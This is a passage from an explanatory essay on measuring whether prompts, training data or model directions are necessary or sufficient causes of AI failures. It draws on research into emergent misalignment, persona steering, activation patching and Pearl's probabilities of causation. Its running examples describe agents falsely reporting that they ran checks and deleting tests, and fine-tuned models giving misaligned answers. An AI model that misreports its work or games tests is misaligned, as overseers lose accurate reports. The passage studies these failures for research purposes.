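For the ablation, Drake and Eberstadt needed a model that misbehaved more often, so they used one fine-tuned on bad medical advice. They removed that model's own persona direction, which was not the one they had transplanted, and its misalignment fell from about 21% to about 10%. Removing a random direction left it at about 22%. The persona direction was therefore necessary, in the circumstances, for roughly half of the misbehaviour.

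| Source of the direction | Effect of adding it | Effect of removing it from the medical-advice model |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on insecure code | 2.83% misaligned, against about 1.1% for random directions | No reduction |
| Model trained on bad medical advice | Clearly above the controls only at the strongest push | From about 21% to about 10% |
| Ordinary instruction-tuned model | More misalignment in all three models tried | No reduction |

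The evidence for sufficiency and necessity comes mostly from different persona directions, so it doesn't show that any single direction is both necessary and sufficient for emergent misalignment, even approximately. The direction from the instruction-tuned model, for example, can produce the behaviour without being what causes it in a particular misbehaving model.

A direction can also have quite different effects in a finished model and during training, so a result from steering a finished model is not evidence about what training will do. When Drake and Eberstadt pushed a model towards the persona throughout full fine-tuning on insecure code, it gave misaligned answers 0.50% of the time, the same as without the push. When they pushed a model away from the persona while training it on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from about 19% to about 28%. They suggest that training overcompensated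 for the push.

### A route the model does not normally use

Even if adding a direction produces a failure, the model may normally fail through a different mechanism. Makelov and colleagues (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching a direction can activate a "dormant pathway", which can affect the output but plays no part in the model's usual behaviour.

For example, suppose a layer produces two numbers. The first is 1 when the prompt mentions a deadline and −1 when it doesn't, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0, although later layers would respond if it changed. A researcher looking for a direction that both distinguishes the prompts and affects the output may choose the diagonal, which gives the two numbers equal weight.

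The activations are (1, 0) with a deadline and (−1, 0) without one. Copying both numbers from the deadline run into the other run gives (1, 0) and has no effect. Copying only the part along the diagonal adds (1, 1), which gives (0, 1). The second number is now 1, which never happens naturally, and the later layers respond to it. A researcher who saw only this second result could wrongly conclude that the diagonal carries the deadline's influence.

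Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 small, on a task where the model chooses between two names. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that patching one direction in an MLP block reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching the whole block increased it by 8%. Patching part of the activation had a much greater effect than patching all of it, which is a strong sign that the patch did something artificial. Checking that the patch is small doesn't rule this out, because in the example above the researcher's change is smaller than the natural difference between the two runs.

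Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that such effects can still be meaningful. They can be useful to someone who only wants to control a model, but they are poor evidence about why an unedited model fails. A researcher who makes a causal claim about one direction should therefore also patch the whole component.

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, tested more directly whether a direction that works for steering also carries the model's ordinary behaviour. They studied refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in Qwen2.5-7B. For refusal, they disrupted connections that normally increase activity along the refusal direction, and a score for the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests fell from 4.9 to −9.7. They then restored only the activity along that direction, leaving the rest of the damage in place, and the score rose to 4.1.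 This recovered 94% of the loss, so most of the damage had acted through that direction.

The results for sycophancy were different. Steering cut the model's average sycophancy score from 80 to 39, and a small set of later connections carried nearly all of this effect. But when the researchers changed the model's instructions from sycophantic to non-sycophantic without steering it, the steering direction accounted for less than a third of the resulting change. An investigator who had seen only the steering result could easily have mistaken a good way to reduce sycophancy for the main way the model produces it.

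### Switching off everything else

A researcher can switch off the rest of the model so that the test doesn't rely on it. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Retrieval and competition*, did this with ESM2-8M, a small model that works on proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and cells nearly always start building the chain with methionine. The model predicts a hidden amino acid from the rest of the chain. When Jedryszek and Crook hid the first amino acid in 63 sequences, the model's top prediction was methionine in 57.

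To find a circuit that predicts methionine at the first position, the researchers repeatedly removed whichever component mattered least, until the prediction failed. The most common result contained the attention heads of the last layer and the MLP blocks of three earlier layers. They then ran the model with everything else set to zero. The circuit still predicted methionine, and more strongly than the full model did.

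This is much better evidence of sufficiency than a successful patch, because the removed components can't have helped. But the isolated circuit also predicted methionine at 41% of the later positions tested, where the full model never did. In the full model, other circuits respond to the surrounding amino acids and outweigh its contribution. The circuit was therefore sufficient to make the right prediction at the start of a protein, but not to confine that prediction to the start.

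A circuit that promotes deleting tests could be active in all 1,000 runs of the coding agent, with other circuits suppressing its effect in 960 of them. If a researcher isolates the circuit, the agent may try to delete tests constantly. That would not show that the circuit is sufficient for the failure in the intact model, because other circuits usually suppress its effect there.

Jedryszek and Crook also tested this competition in the intact model. The six sequences on which it had failed to predict methionine each repeated a single amino acid, such as alanine. When the researchers copied the output of the most important attention head from successful runs into runs on repetitive sequences like these, the model still didn't predict methionine in any of them. In a separate test with alanine chains of increasing length, the score for methionine stayed about the same while the score for alanine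 rose, overtaking it after nine or ten repeats. Whether the same signal was sufficient therefore depended on the strength of the competition.

Components that are sufficient together may look unimportant alone. In one pair of heads, one head alone produced the methionine prediction in 50% of sequences, and the other did so in 5%. Adding their separate outputs produced it in only 15%. When one head's output could influence the other head, as in the normal model, the pair produced it in 100%.

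A sufficiency result also depends on how much the researcher switched off. Jedryszek and Crook found that this pair of heads was enough when they disabled other components only at the hidden position and let the model process the rest of the sequence normally. When they disabled other components at every position, attention in the first and last layers was no longer enough, and the success rate fell to zero. Restoring three MLP blocks at the marker that begins every sequence raised it to 80%.

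Researchers may not find a small circuit that passes this test. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) studied how four language models represent whether something is alive. Disrupting just 20 highly ranked connections removed over 90% of the measured effect in every model, but the circuits that could reproduce the behaviour were often large and spread out. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) found a larger gap between necessity and sufficiency in models that answer questions about the positions of objects in pictures. The measure of sufficiency stayed at zero until the circuit included nearly all the attention heads, so the researchers used necessity to choose which heads to steer.

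These results show that finding a few connections whose removal stops a behaviour is no reason to expect that those connections alone could produce it. The models may still have organised circuits, since setting most of a network to zero or to activations from another prompt may disrupt whatever remains.

### Reading sufficiency as necessity

Robinson warned against treating necessary conditions as sufficient. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn that interpretability researchers often make the reverse mistake of treating sufficient components as necessary. A researcher patches some components, sees the behaviour change, and calls them "the mechanism". But another set of components might have had the same effect, and the behaviour might have survived without the patched ones.

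The warning is right for patches that restore a behaviour, but Joshi and colleagues state it too broadly. Their formal definition covers any change to the components that shifts the model's output, including noising, which breaks the behaviour and is evidence that the components are necessary. They do recommend testing in both directions, as Heimersheim and Nanda advise.

They also argue that patching experiments can't establish necessity, because necessity is a counterfactual claim about a particular case and these experiments measure average effects. This seems too pessimistic, since a researcher can rerun a single prompt with the same random choices but without the component. Most of the remaining difficulties affect any ablation.

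Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers to see how often researchers' language goes beyond their evidence. They used the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal claim. At the lowest level, activity in a component correlates with a behaviour. At the next, changing the activity changes the behaviour. At the highest, a particular case would have turned out differently if the activity had been different. For each claim, they compared the level of the method with the level the wording suggested.

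The wording suggested a higher level than the method in 53.5% of the claims. The figure falls to 47% without the cases that rest only on conventional phrases, such as "the circuit" for whatever circuit the researchers found. Papers about discovering circuits averaged 64%.

These numbers are less damning than they seem, partly because the audit treats "encodes" as a claim of the highest level, although many researchers use the word to mean only that they can read some information from the activations. Language models also did the annotation, under human oversight, and agreed only moderately about the level of each claim (0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Joshi and colleagues themselves say that nobody should cite the result as evidence that the field's findings are untrustworthy. They also did not count claims that confuse sufficiency with necessity, so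 the result does not show how common that error is.

In 2025, Neel Nanda and others put forward a pragmatic reply, that researchers should choose measurable tasks that stand in for their real goals and judge methods by their performance on those tasks. If steering along a direction stops the coding agent from deleting tests and does no other harm, it may not matter whether that direction was necessary for the failure, sufficient for it, or its usual cause.

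Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a stand-in task is useful only if it carries over to the real one, which depends on whether the method found something relevant beyond the original data. They point to tools for reading model activations that worked on one kind of data and failed on another. The warning is fair, but an engineer can test a method on new data without knowing why it works. The pragmatic view therefore suits people who want to prevent a failure. It doesn't help someone who has to explain the failure, because a successful fix doesn't establish why it happened.

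### The same dispute in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have argued about these words for years. They often call a group of neurons "necessary" if silencing it stops a behaviour, and "sufficient" if activating it produces the behaviour. In 2017 Gomez-Marin objected, in *Causal circuit explanations of behavior*, that such experiments only reproduce a behaviour in a context the researcher has set up, and may not reveal how it comes about naturally. This is much the same as the worry about steering.

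Yoshihara and Yoshihara argued in 2018 that neuroscientists misapply the phrase "necessary and sufficient" and should abandon it. Neurocritic (2018) reports in *An epidemic of "Necessary and Sufficient" neurons* that they counted only three "command neurons" that met the strict criteria, one each in a lobster, a sea slug and a fruit fly. Anderson and Sternberg (2019) rejected the criticism in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"* and defended the phrase, which geneticists have long used.

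The phrase "necessary and sufficient" does little harm among specialists who take it as shorthand for the results of two experiments. It is riskier when readers take it to mean that the neurons always produce the behaviour and that nothing else can. The Transmitter's *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited for the study of complex systems* points out that even changing how a social encounter between animals is set up could alter the state of other brain regions, and so change which neurons seem necessary or sufficient.

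Researchers who test only one of the two relations can also overlook a cause. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* gives the example of the dentate gyrus, a brain region involved in memory. Several studies had argued that it wasn't necessary for retrieving memories, and anyone who relied on them might never have discovered that activating it can be sufficient to trigger retrieval.

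## How should a partial cause be described and measured?

Few of the prompts, components and directions that researchers have tested were strictly necessary or sufficient for a failure. Mackie precisely described causes that are neither, and there are several ways to measure how close such a cause comes to being necessary or sufficient.

### One part of one sufficient set

In Mackie's fuller account of the house fire, the short circuit, the inflammable material and the missing sprinkler were sufficient for the fire only together. This set of conditions wasn't necessary, because a fire could have started in other ways, but the rest of the set would not have started one without the short circuit. Mackie calls a cause like the short circuit an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition.

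A is an INUS condition of a failure if the failure occurs exactly when "(A and X) or Y" is true. X stands for the other conditions in A's sufficient set, and Y stands for all the other sufficient sets. Neither A nor X is sufficient alone.

Suppose an agent has to run some checks on a piece of software and report the results. In exactly two situations, it falsely reports that it ran them. In the first, the prompt mentions a deadline and the checks are slow. In the second, the checking tool is broken and the report form has no option for "not run". The deadline is an INUS condition of the false report. A deadline alone doesn't cause a false report when the checks are fast, and a broken tool and a form without the "not run" option can together cause one without a deadline.

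On Mackie's account, someone who says that the deadline caused a particular false report is usually making four claims: the deadline belongs to such a set, the prompt mentioned it, the checks were slow, and the other set (a broken tool and a bad form) was incomplete. The last claim is needed because, if the tool was also broken and the form was bad, deleting the deadline would not have prevented the false report.

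An investigator can know that something is an INUS condition without being able to list X and Y. Mackie compares this to knowing that someone is at the door without knowing who. An engineer who deletes the deadline from a failing prompt and gets an honest report has learned that the deadline was an indispensable part of a set of conditions sufficient for the failure. The engineer still doesn't know that slow checks were the other part, so can't say which other prompts are at risk.

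One cause can also belong to several sets. In Mackie's example, an injured wicket-keeper can neither bat nor take a vital catch. Either problem was enough to lose the cricket match, so neither was necessary, but the team would have won without the injury. Similarly, one line in a prompt might activate two components that are each enough to cause a failure. Ablating either component alone would not prevent the failure, but deleting the line would.

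Mackie assumes that some combination of conditions settles whether the outcome occurs, so for a language model, the random draws have to count as part of X. A bigger limitation is that a factor either is an INUS condition or isn't. A factor that contributes to only one of a thousand failures qualifies, and so does one that contributes to 999 of them.

### Two shares from the fourfold table

Qualitative comparative analysis, a method for finding combinations of conditions that lead to an outcome, has a score for each relation. Ragin, in *Set Relations in Social Research* (2006), defines them as simple shares of the cases in a fourfold table:

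necessity score = failures with the factor ÷ all failures

sufficiency score = failures with the factor ÷ all runs with the factor

In the 1,000 runs of the coding agent, the deadline's necessity score is 40 ÷ 40, or 1.0, and its sufficiency score is 40 ÷ 400, or 0.1. Ragin thinks it is hard to claim even rough sufficiency when the score is below 0.75.

The number of cases matters too. Three failures in three runs give a perfect sufficiency score, but this would happen 27% of the time if the true failure rate were 65%. Seventeen failures in 20 runs give a lower score, 0.85, but are better evidence that the true rate is above 65%, because 17 or more failures would occur only about 4% of the time at a 65% rate.

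A high necessity score can be trivial. Every failing prompt was in English, so English also scores 1.0. The textbook chapter *Analysis of necessity* illustrates this with an invented table of air and fire. Air is present in all five cases of fire, so its necessity score is perfect, but fire occurs in only 4% of the 125 cases with air. This percentage is the method's measure of coverage, and it has the same formula as the sufficiency score.

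*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) examines a collection of attacks on AI agents. Replies from outside services carried the malicious content in 84.9% of 9,199 successful attacks, but they also carried it in 84.6% of the tasks that the researchers could classify. The high share came from how the benchmark's designers had built the tasks, and the data didn't show whether this route was more dangerous than the other.

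Low coverage doesn't always make a necessary condition trivial. The deadline's coverage is only 0.1, but the 600 good runs without a deadline suggest that it matters, and neither score uses them. Software for the method therefore reports a third score, the relevance of necessity. This is the number of runs without the factor divided by the number of runs that lacked the factor, the failure, or both. The deadline scores 600 ÷ 960, or about 0.63. English scores zero because no run lacked it.

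The necessity score also depends on how common the factor is. Suppose an agent fails in 21% of runs with some factor and 10% of runs without it. If 100 of 1,000 runs have the factor, it is present in 21 of the 111 failures, so its necessity score is 0.19. If 900 of the runs have it, it is present in 189 of the 199 failures and the score is 0.95, even though the agent fails at the same rates with and without the factor. The sufficiency score is 0.21 in both cases, but it includes runs that would have failed without the factor.

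### Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

In 1999, Judea Pearl defined two probabilities that deal with both problems. They concern what would have happened to the same case if the factor had been added or removed. *Probabilities of causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2000) shows how much an experiment can reveal about them. Let X be 1 if a case has the factor and 0 if it doesn't, and let Y be 1 if the case fails. Y₁ is the outcome the case would have with the factor, and Y₀ is the outcome it would have without it.

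The probability of necessity is

PN = P(Y₀ = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1)

Among cases that had the factor and failed, this is the probability that a case would not have failed without the factor. The probability of sufficiency is

PS = P(Y₁ = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0)

Among cases that had neither the factor nor the failure, this is the probability that adding the factor would have made a case fail.

An experimenter who assigns the factor at random can measure the failure rate with it, p1, and without it, p0. If the factor never prevents a failure, these two rates are enough:

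PN = (p1 − p0) ÷ p1

PS = (p1 − p0) ÷ (1 − p0)

For example, removing the persona direction from the medical-advice model cut its rate of misaligned answers from about 21% to about 10%. The formulas give a PN of 0.11 ÷ 0.21, or 0.52, and a PS of 0.11 ÷ 0.90, or 0.12.

But the direction may also have prevented some misaligned answers. The two columns below show the extreme possibilities for 100 cases.

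| | Factor never prevents failure | Factor prevents as many failures as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Fails either way | 10 | 0 |
| Fails only with the factor | 11 | 21 |
| Fails only without the factor | 0 | 10 |
| Fails neither way | 79 | 69 |
| PN | 11 ÷ 21 = 0.52 | 21 ÷ 21 = 1 |
| PS | 11 ÷ 90 = 0.12 | 21 ÷ 90 = 0.23 |

Both columns produce 21 failures with the factor and 10 without it, so the two failure rates can't show which is right.

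To get the general bounds, let c be the share of cases that fail only with the factor and b the share that fail only without it. Cases that fail either way count towards both p1 and p0, so p1 − p0 = c − b. PN is c ÷ p1 and PS is c ÷ (1 − p0). If b is zero, c is p1 − p0, which gives the two formulas above. If b is more than zero, c is larger than p1 − p0, so the formulas give lower bounds.

There are upper limits as well. The cases in c all fail with the factor, so c can't exceed p1. None of them fails without it, so c can't exceed 1 − p0 either. This leads to the bounds that Tian and Pearl prove:

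max(0, p1 − p0) ÷ p1 ≤ PN ≤ min(p1, 1 − p0) ÷ p1

max(0, p1 − p0) ÷ (1 − p0) ≤ PS ≤ min(p1, 1 − p0) ÷ (1 − p0)

For the persona direction, PN is therefore between 0.52 and 1, and PS between 0.12 and 0.23. The direction was necessary for at least about half of the misaligned answers, and possibly for all of them. (These limits take the measured rates as exact. A small experiment would make them wider.)

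If the company assigned deadlines at random, PN is 1 and PS is 0.1 for the coding agent, the same as the two shares. The agent never failed without a deadline, so a deadline had no failures to prevent, and we need no assumption about prevention.

The lower bound on PN is above one half whenever p1 is more than twice p0. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often used this rule to decide whether an exposure "more probably than not" caused someone's illness. The rule is sound if the two rates come from a fair comparison, but a smaller ratio doesn't show that PN is one half or less. If the factor raises the failure rate by 50%, for example, the lower bound is one third, and the true PN could still be 1.

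### When the comparison isn't fair

If users mention deadlines mostly when their tasks are hard, runs with a deadline may fail more often because those tasks are harder. In that case, the failure rates in ordinary logs aren't the p1 and p0 that the formulas require. Logs can still be useful when combined with an experiment, as Tian and Pearl show with an invented lawsuit over a patient who died after taking a drug.

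| Deaths per 1,000 people | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment | 16 | 14 |
| People who chose for themselves | 2 | 28 |

The experiment alone gives a PN of at least 2 ÷ 16, or 0.125, which doesn't help the patient's family much. But it also implies that 28 of the 2,000 people who chose for themselves would have died if nobody had taken the drug. There were 28 deaths among those who didn't take it, so none of the drug's users would have died without it. The drug was therefore necessary for both deaths among its users, and PN is 1. PS is no more than 0.031, so nearly all the survivors who avoided the drug would also have survived if they had taken it.

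A developer could combine a prompt experiment with usage logs in the same way, as long as both cover the same mix of tasks. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) describes how to narrow the bounds by another method, using whatever the researcher already knows about how the causes are connected.

The assumption that a factor never prevents a failure can be wrong even when it sounds obvious. In *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026) split questions about images and videos into smaller steps and gave 12 models correct answers, wrong answers or no answers to the earlier steps. Wrong answers made every model worse at perception and spatial reasoning. But on the later, more cognitive steps, 10 of the 12 models did better with wrong answers than with none. Each wrong answer came with its question, which may have helped by showing the model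 how to break the problem down.

### What counts as one case?

PN and PS describe what would have happened to the same case, so a researcher has to decide what counts as a case. It could be one sampled answer, a prompt or a whole trained model.

A partial cause is hardest to measure when the model samples its answers. If an agent failed with a deadline in its prompt, we want to know whether that answer would have been good without the deadline. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) argues that the natural way to find out is to rerun the model on the changed prompt with new random draws. This works for any model, including commercial ones whose sampling process is hidden. But the new run is independent of the original outcome, so the probability of necessity (PN) is 1 − p0, where p0 is the failure rate without the deadline, and the probability of sufficiency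 (PS) is p1, the failure rate with it.

When the probability of necessity (PN) is estimated from fresh reruns, even an irrelevant factor can have a high PN. Suppose an agent fails 10% of the time whether or not its prompt contains a certain word. PN for the word is then 0.90, because 90% of new runs without the word succeed. New runs with the word would succeed just as often. Fresh reruns can show what might have happened, but to learn what a factor contributed, a researcher has to compare reruns with it to reruns without it.

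The alternative is to keep the random draws fixed while changing the prompt. The irrelevant word then correctly gets a PN of zero, because the same failure occurs without it. Beckers objects that the established method for doing this is biased towards answers close to the original, which makes it harder to find changes that would have led to a different answer. That is a drawback if the aim is to explain a failure. The method also requires control of the sampling process.

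An agent's environment can be random too. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 intermediate states of a simulated task in which tools sometimes failed at random, then continued from each state using a fixed procedure instead of a language model. Copies restored from the same state always behaved alike, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files had omitted the random number generator's position in its sequence. When the researchers restored this as well, every copy matched the original. Agreement between replays is therefore not enough to show that they reproduce the original run.

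If a prompt always gets the same answer, the researcher can run it with and without the factor and count the cases. In one of Jalal-Kamali's ablation tests, removing a direction reduced derailing from 21 of 50 prompts to 9. From these totals alone, PN is at least 12 ÷ 21, or 0.57, and PS is at least 12 ÷ 41, or 0.29. The model stopped derailing on 14 prompts and started on two others. If these changes weren't due to chance, PN was 14 ÷ 21, or 0.67, and PS was 14 ÷ 41, or 0.34. The simple formulas would then give values that are too low, because the direction would have prevented derailing on two prompts.

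When the cause being studied is a factor in training, each trained model is one case. A thousand answers from one model give a good estimate of how often that model fails, but they show the effect of the training in only one case.

### Why the numbers change with the background

The agent that falsely reports its checks could have very different scores at three companies. In the table below, the conditions are independent, and "bad form" means a form with no "not run" option.

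| | Slow checks | Broken tool and bad form | p1 | p0 | PN | PS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 30% | 5% | 33.5% | 5% | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Company B | 90% | 5% | 90.5% | 5% | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Company C | 30% | 50% | 65% | 50% | 0.23 | 0.30 |

The deadline's probability of sufficiency (PS) equals the share of runs with slow checks. In Mackie's terms, a factor's PS is the frequency of X, the other conditions it needs to produce the effect. The deadline's probability of necessity (PN) is low at Company C because the other sufficient set, Y, is common there, so many of the false reports would have occurred without the deadline. The agent is the same at all three companies, so neither number is a property of the deadline or the agent alone.

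Tian and Pearl use the difference between necessity and sufficiency to explain why people say that a match caused a fire and rarely mention the oxygen. The fire needed both, so the probability of necessity (PN) is 1 for each. But a lit match is nearly always sufficient because oxygen is nearly always present, while oxygen is rarely sufficient because people seldom strike matches. An explanation that lists every factor with a high PN will therefore include many background conditions like oxygen.

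The same thing happens in experiments on models. Hu and colleagues measured the sufficiency of a step by supplying only its correct answer. In one task this raised accuracy from 27% to 65%, fixing 52% of the errors (0.38 ÷ 0.73). They measured necessity by withholding one correct answer while supplying all the others. Four of the models generally lost less than the rest when one answer was withheld, and gained more when only one was supplied. The same step was therefore less necessary and more sufficient for these models, probably because they could work out more of the remaining steps themselves.

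### Repair and prediction

In *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026) distinguish analysing a failure to avoid it from analysing it to reproduce it. They study simulated self-driving cars that crash on tracks with obstacles. In one case, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 alone were enough to reproduce the crash. Removing obstacle 3 from the full track didn't prevent the crash, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 were also enough to cause it. Removing both 1 and 3 did prevent it, though those two alone could not cause it.

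They conclude that neither kind of explanation can be deduced from the other. This is true of a single explanation, but someone with a complete list of the sufficient sets could work out what to remove by choosing at least one obstacle from each set, provided that no obstacle ever prevents a crash. Such a list is rarely available, because the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of obstacles.

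Necessity is therefore the better guide to repair. To find changes that would prevent a crash, Yaacov and colleagues varied only obstacles from sets whose removal prevented it. In the simpler of two simulators, random changes to the scene prevented the crash just as often but usually altered the scene much more. In the harder simulator, varying only those obstacles also succeeded more often than random changes did.

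PN is the right number for someone who wants to repair runs that have already failed, for instance by rerunning them without the factor. It can mislead someone who plans to remove the factor everywhere. In the second column of the table of 100 cases, PN is 1, meaning that every failure would have gone away without the factor. But removing the factor also causes ten new failures, so the failure rate falls only from 21% to 10%. An engineer who wants a permanent fix should look at the difference between p1 and p0, and check that nothing else gets worse.

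Sufficiency is more useful for prediction. PS is the share of runs now going well that would fail if the company added deadlines to their prompts. To predict the total failure rate of runs with a deadline, the company needs p1, which also counts runs that would have failed without one. Neither figure would hold for a company with slower checks. An engineer who knows the whole sufficient set can make a better prediction for that company by counting how often its runs would meet every condition in the set. The engineer can also produce new test cases by keeping that set fixed and varying everything else.

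### Does blame require either?

Someone who shoots and kills a person from 1,000 metres away is to blame for the death, even though nearly all such shots miss. In this example from Tian and Pearl, the probability of sufficiency (PS) is very low and the probability of necessity (PN) is close to 1. So someone can be to blame for a harm even if what they did rarely causes it. A developer can't escape blame for an agent's attack on a real company just by showing that the same setup was harmless in 99% of runs.

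Blame doesn't require necessity either. Mackie discusses Smith and Jones, who commit a crime that their organisation would have sent others to commit if they had not. Their actions weren't necessary for the crime, but nobody would excuse them for that reason. He also describes a man whose heart is hit by two bullets at the same moment. Either bullet alone would have killed him, so neither was necessary for his death. Mackie thinks we would hesitate to say that either bullet caused the death, though most people would still blame both shooters.

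In those cases each action was at least sufficient in the circumstances. But suppose three people push a car over a cliff when any two of them could have done it. No single push was necessary or sufficient, yet all three people seem to be to blame. Like the actions of Smith, Jones and the shooters, each push was an indispensable part of some set of conditions that was sufficient and complete. This description is close to Mackie's INUS condition, without his requirement that no other sufficient set was complete.

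A measure of responsibility that Yaacov and colleagues use to rank obstacles handles such cases well. A factor's score is one divided by the size of the smallest set of factors that includes it and whose removal would have prevented the outcome, counting only sets in which every member is needed. Each of the two shooters scores one half. Each person who pushed the car also scores one half, because stopping it would have meant removing two of them.

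The measure gives oxygen a full score of 1 for the fire, so it can't measure blame by itself. Blame also depends on what people could foresee and what they had a duty to prevent. Suppose the agent falsely reports its checks in a run with a deadline, slow checks, a broken tool and a bad form. The measure gives the deadline and the form one half each. But if the person who designed the form knew that the tool often broke, and the person who set the deadline didn't know that the checks were slow, the designer deserves more of the blame.

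## Can a training factor be sufficient to cause misalignment?

Testing whether something in a model's training caused its misbehaviour is harder than testing whether a line in its prompt did. A researcher can delete a line and rerun the model in minutes, but removing a dataset means training the model again without it. Retraining the largest models is so expensive that developers seldom do it. Researchers usually work with smaller models instead, or add a short round of fine-tuning to a finished one.

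The result of a training run also depends on a random seed, which sets things like the order of the examples. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, taught a small model to answer the made-up word "frobnitz" with another made-up word, "QZXBT". The model first saw ten examples, then went through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Some early answers containing QZXBT earned a bonus. In three runs with identical settings but different seeds, the trained models gave QZXBT on 100%, 40% and 70% of the test prompts. Someone who compared a large bonus with a small one using a single run of each could easily have got 40% with the large bonus and 70% with the small one, and concluded that large bonuses work less well.

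### Removing data, adding data and estimating influence

A researcher can test whether a training factor was necessary by removing it and training again. In a closely matched earlier experiment, Nautiyal retrained the model without the answers that had earned the bonus. The share of test prompts on which the model gave the planted word fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points on the three seeds. Removing the same number of other answers changed nothing, so the loss of data alone did not cause the drop. But the bonus was necessary for only about a third of the behaviour on the first seed, where the retrained model still gave the word on about 65% of the prompts, presumably because the ten initial examples had already taught it.

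To test whether a factor is sufficient, a researcher adds it to the training of a model that behaves well. The test needs a control, because almost any further training can change how a model behaves. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, found that fine-tuning models on maths problems with worked reasoning made them comply with harmful requests more often, by an average of 5.27 percentage points. To check whether the wording of the questions was enough to cause this, they also trained models on the same questions with the task of copying out earlier text. The rate fell by only 0.05 points, so the reasoning seems to have mattered.

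Researchers can also estimate a training example's influence without retraining, by calculating how the example changed the model's weights. This takes much less compute, but the result is a prediction about a training run that nobody has carried out.

### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

The best-known additive experiments studied emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues reported them in 2025 and published them in *Nature* in 2026. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the three datasets in the original design.

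| Dataset | What the user asks for | What the model learns to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Help with an ordinary coding task | Code with a security flaw and no warning |
| Secure code | Help with the same tasks | Safe code |
| Insecure code for teaching | Flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on security | The same flawed code |

After training, the researchers asked each model questions unrelated to code, such as how to make a quick buck. Models trained on the insecure code sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice. Models trained on either of the other datasets did not become broadly misaligned.

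The effect of the insecure code varied greatly between models. Drake and Eberstadt give the original rates for three of them.

| Model trained on insecure code | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | About 50% |
| GPT-4o | About 20% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 4.7% |

GPT-4o gave essentially no misaligned answers without this training. If the training raised its rate from 0% to 20%, the probability of necessity (PN) for a misaligned answer is 1, since none of those answers would have occurred otherwise. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is 0.2, since the training turned only a fifth of the good answers into bad ones. Qwen2.5-Coder's PN is also 1 if it started from zero, but its PS is below 0.05. When Betley and colleagues reworded the questions to resemble coding tasks, GPT-4o's rate rose to 65%, so PS also depends heavily on the questions.

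PN compares training on insecure code with no such training, so a PN of 1 doesn't mean that only insecure code can misalign GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that fine-tuning GPT-4o on incorrect advice in various fields also produced broad misalignment, while correct advice in the same fields did not. In Mackie's terms, several sets of conditions are each sufficient for misalignment.

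The figures also change if each case is a whole trained model, and a model "fails" when it gives misaligned answers clearly more often than one trained on secure code. Every copy of GPT-4o given this training might then fail, which would make PS close to 1. Both numbers can be right, because the training may reliably produce a model that misbehaves occasionally.

### The same code, requested for teaching

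The teaching dataset is a counterexample to the claim that insecure code alone is sufficient for emergent misalignment. Models trained on it learned to write the same flawed code but behaved well on the standard questions. The comparison is close to Mill's method of difference, because only the users' requests changed. Betley and colleagues suggested that a model can fit the teaching examples without representing the assistant in them as intending harm. If so, the sufficient set of factors includes both the flawed code and the lack of an innocent reason for it.

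Models that barely change are also counterexamples. Drake and Eberstadt's persona study trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code in two ways. The model gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time when training adjusted only a small set of added weights, and 0.3% of the time when it adjusted all the weights.

But a model that seems aligned on standard questions may still give misaligned answers when the wording changes. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the teaching dataset with seven different seeds and again found almost no misalignment on the standard questions. They then put the same questions inside text resembling the training prompts, which said that the user was preparing materials for a class and that the request was legitimate. With this wording, the models gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time. Models trained on secure code almost never gave misaligned answers with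 either wording, so the classroom wording was not enough by itself to cause misalignment.

Whether GPT-4.1 counts as a non-failing case therefore depends on how we define "failure". If it means misaligned answers to ordinary questions, GPT-4.1 is still a counterexample. If it means misaligned answers to any harmless prompt, the insecure code did cause a failure in GPT-4.1, though a much smaller one than it caused without the innocent requests. GPT-4o is a better counterexample, since its rate was only 0.3% even with the classroom wording.

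Dubiński and colleagues found a much larger hidden effect when they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. They asked each model the standard questions twice, once normally and once with an instruction to format the answer as a string of Python code.

| Share of insecure code in the training data | GPT-4o, normal | GPT-4o, Python format | GPT-4.1, normal | GPT-4.1, Python format |
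|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

When 10% of the mixture was ordinary conversation, nearly all the misalignment disappeared from the normal answers. An investigator who asked only the normal questions would have concluded that a dataset made up almost entirely of insecure code is harmless. The answers given under the Python instruction show that the training had still changed the models a great deal, and that a modest amount of insecure code was enough to produce most of this effect in GPT-4o.

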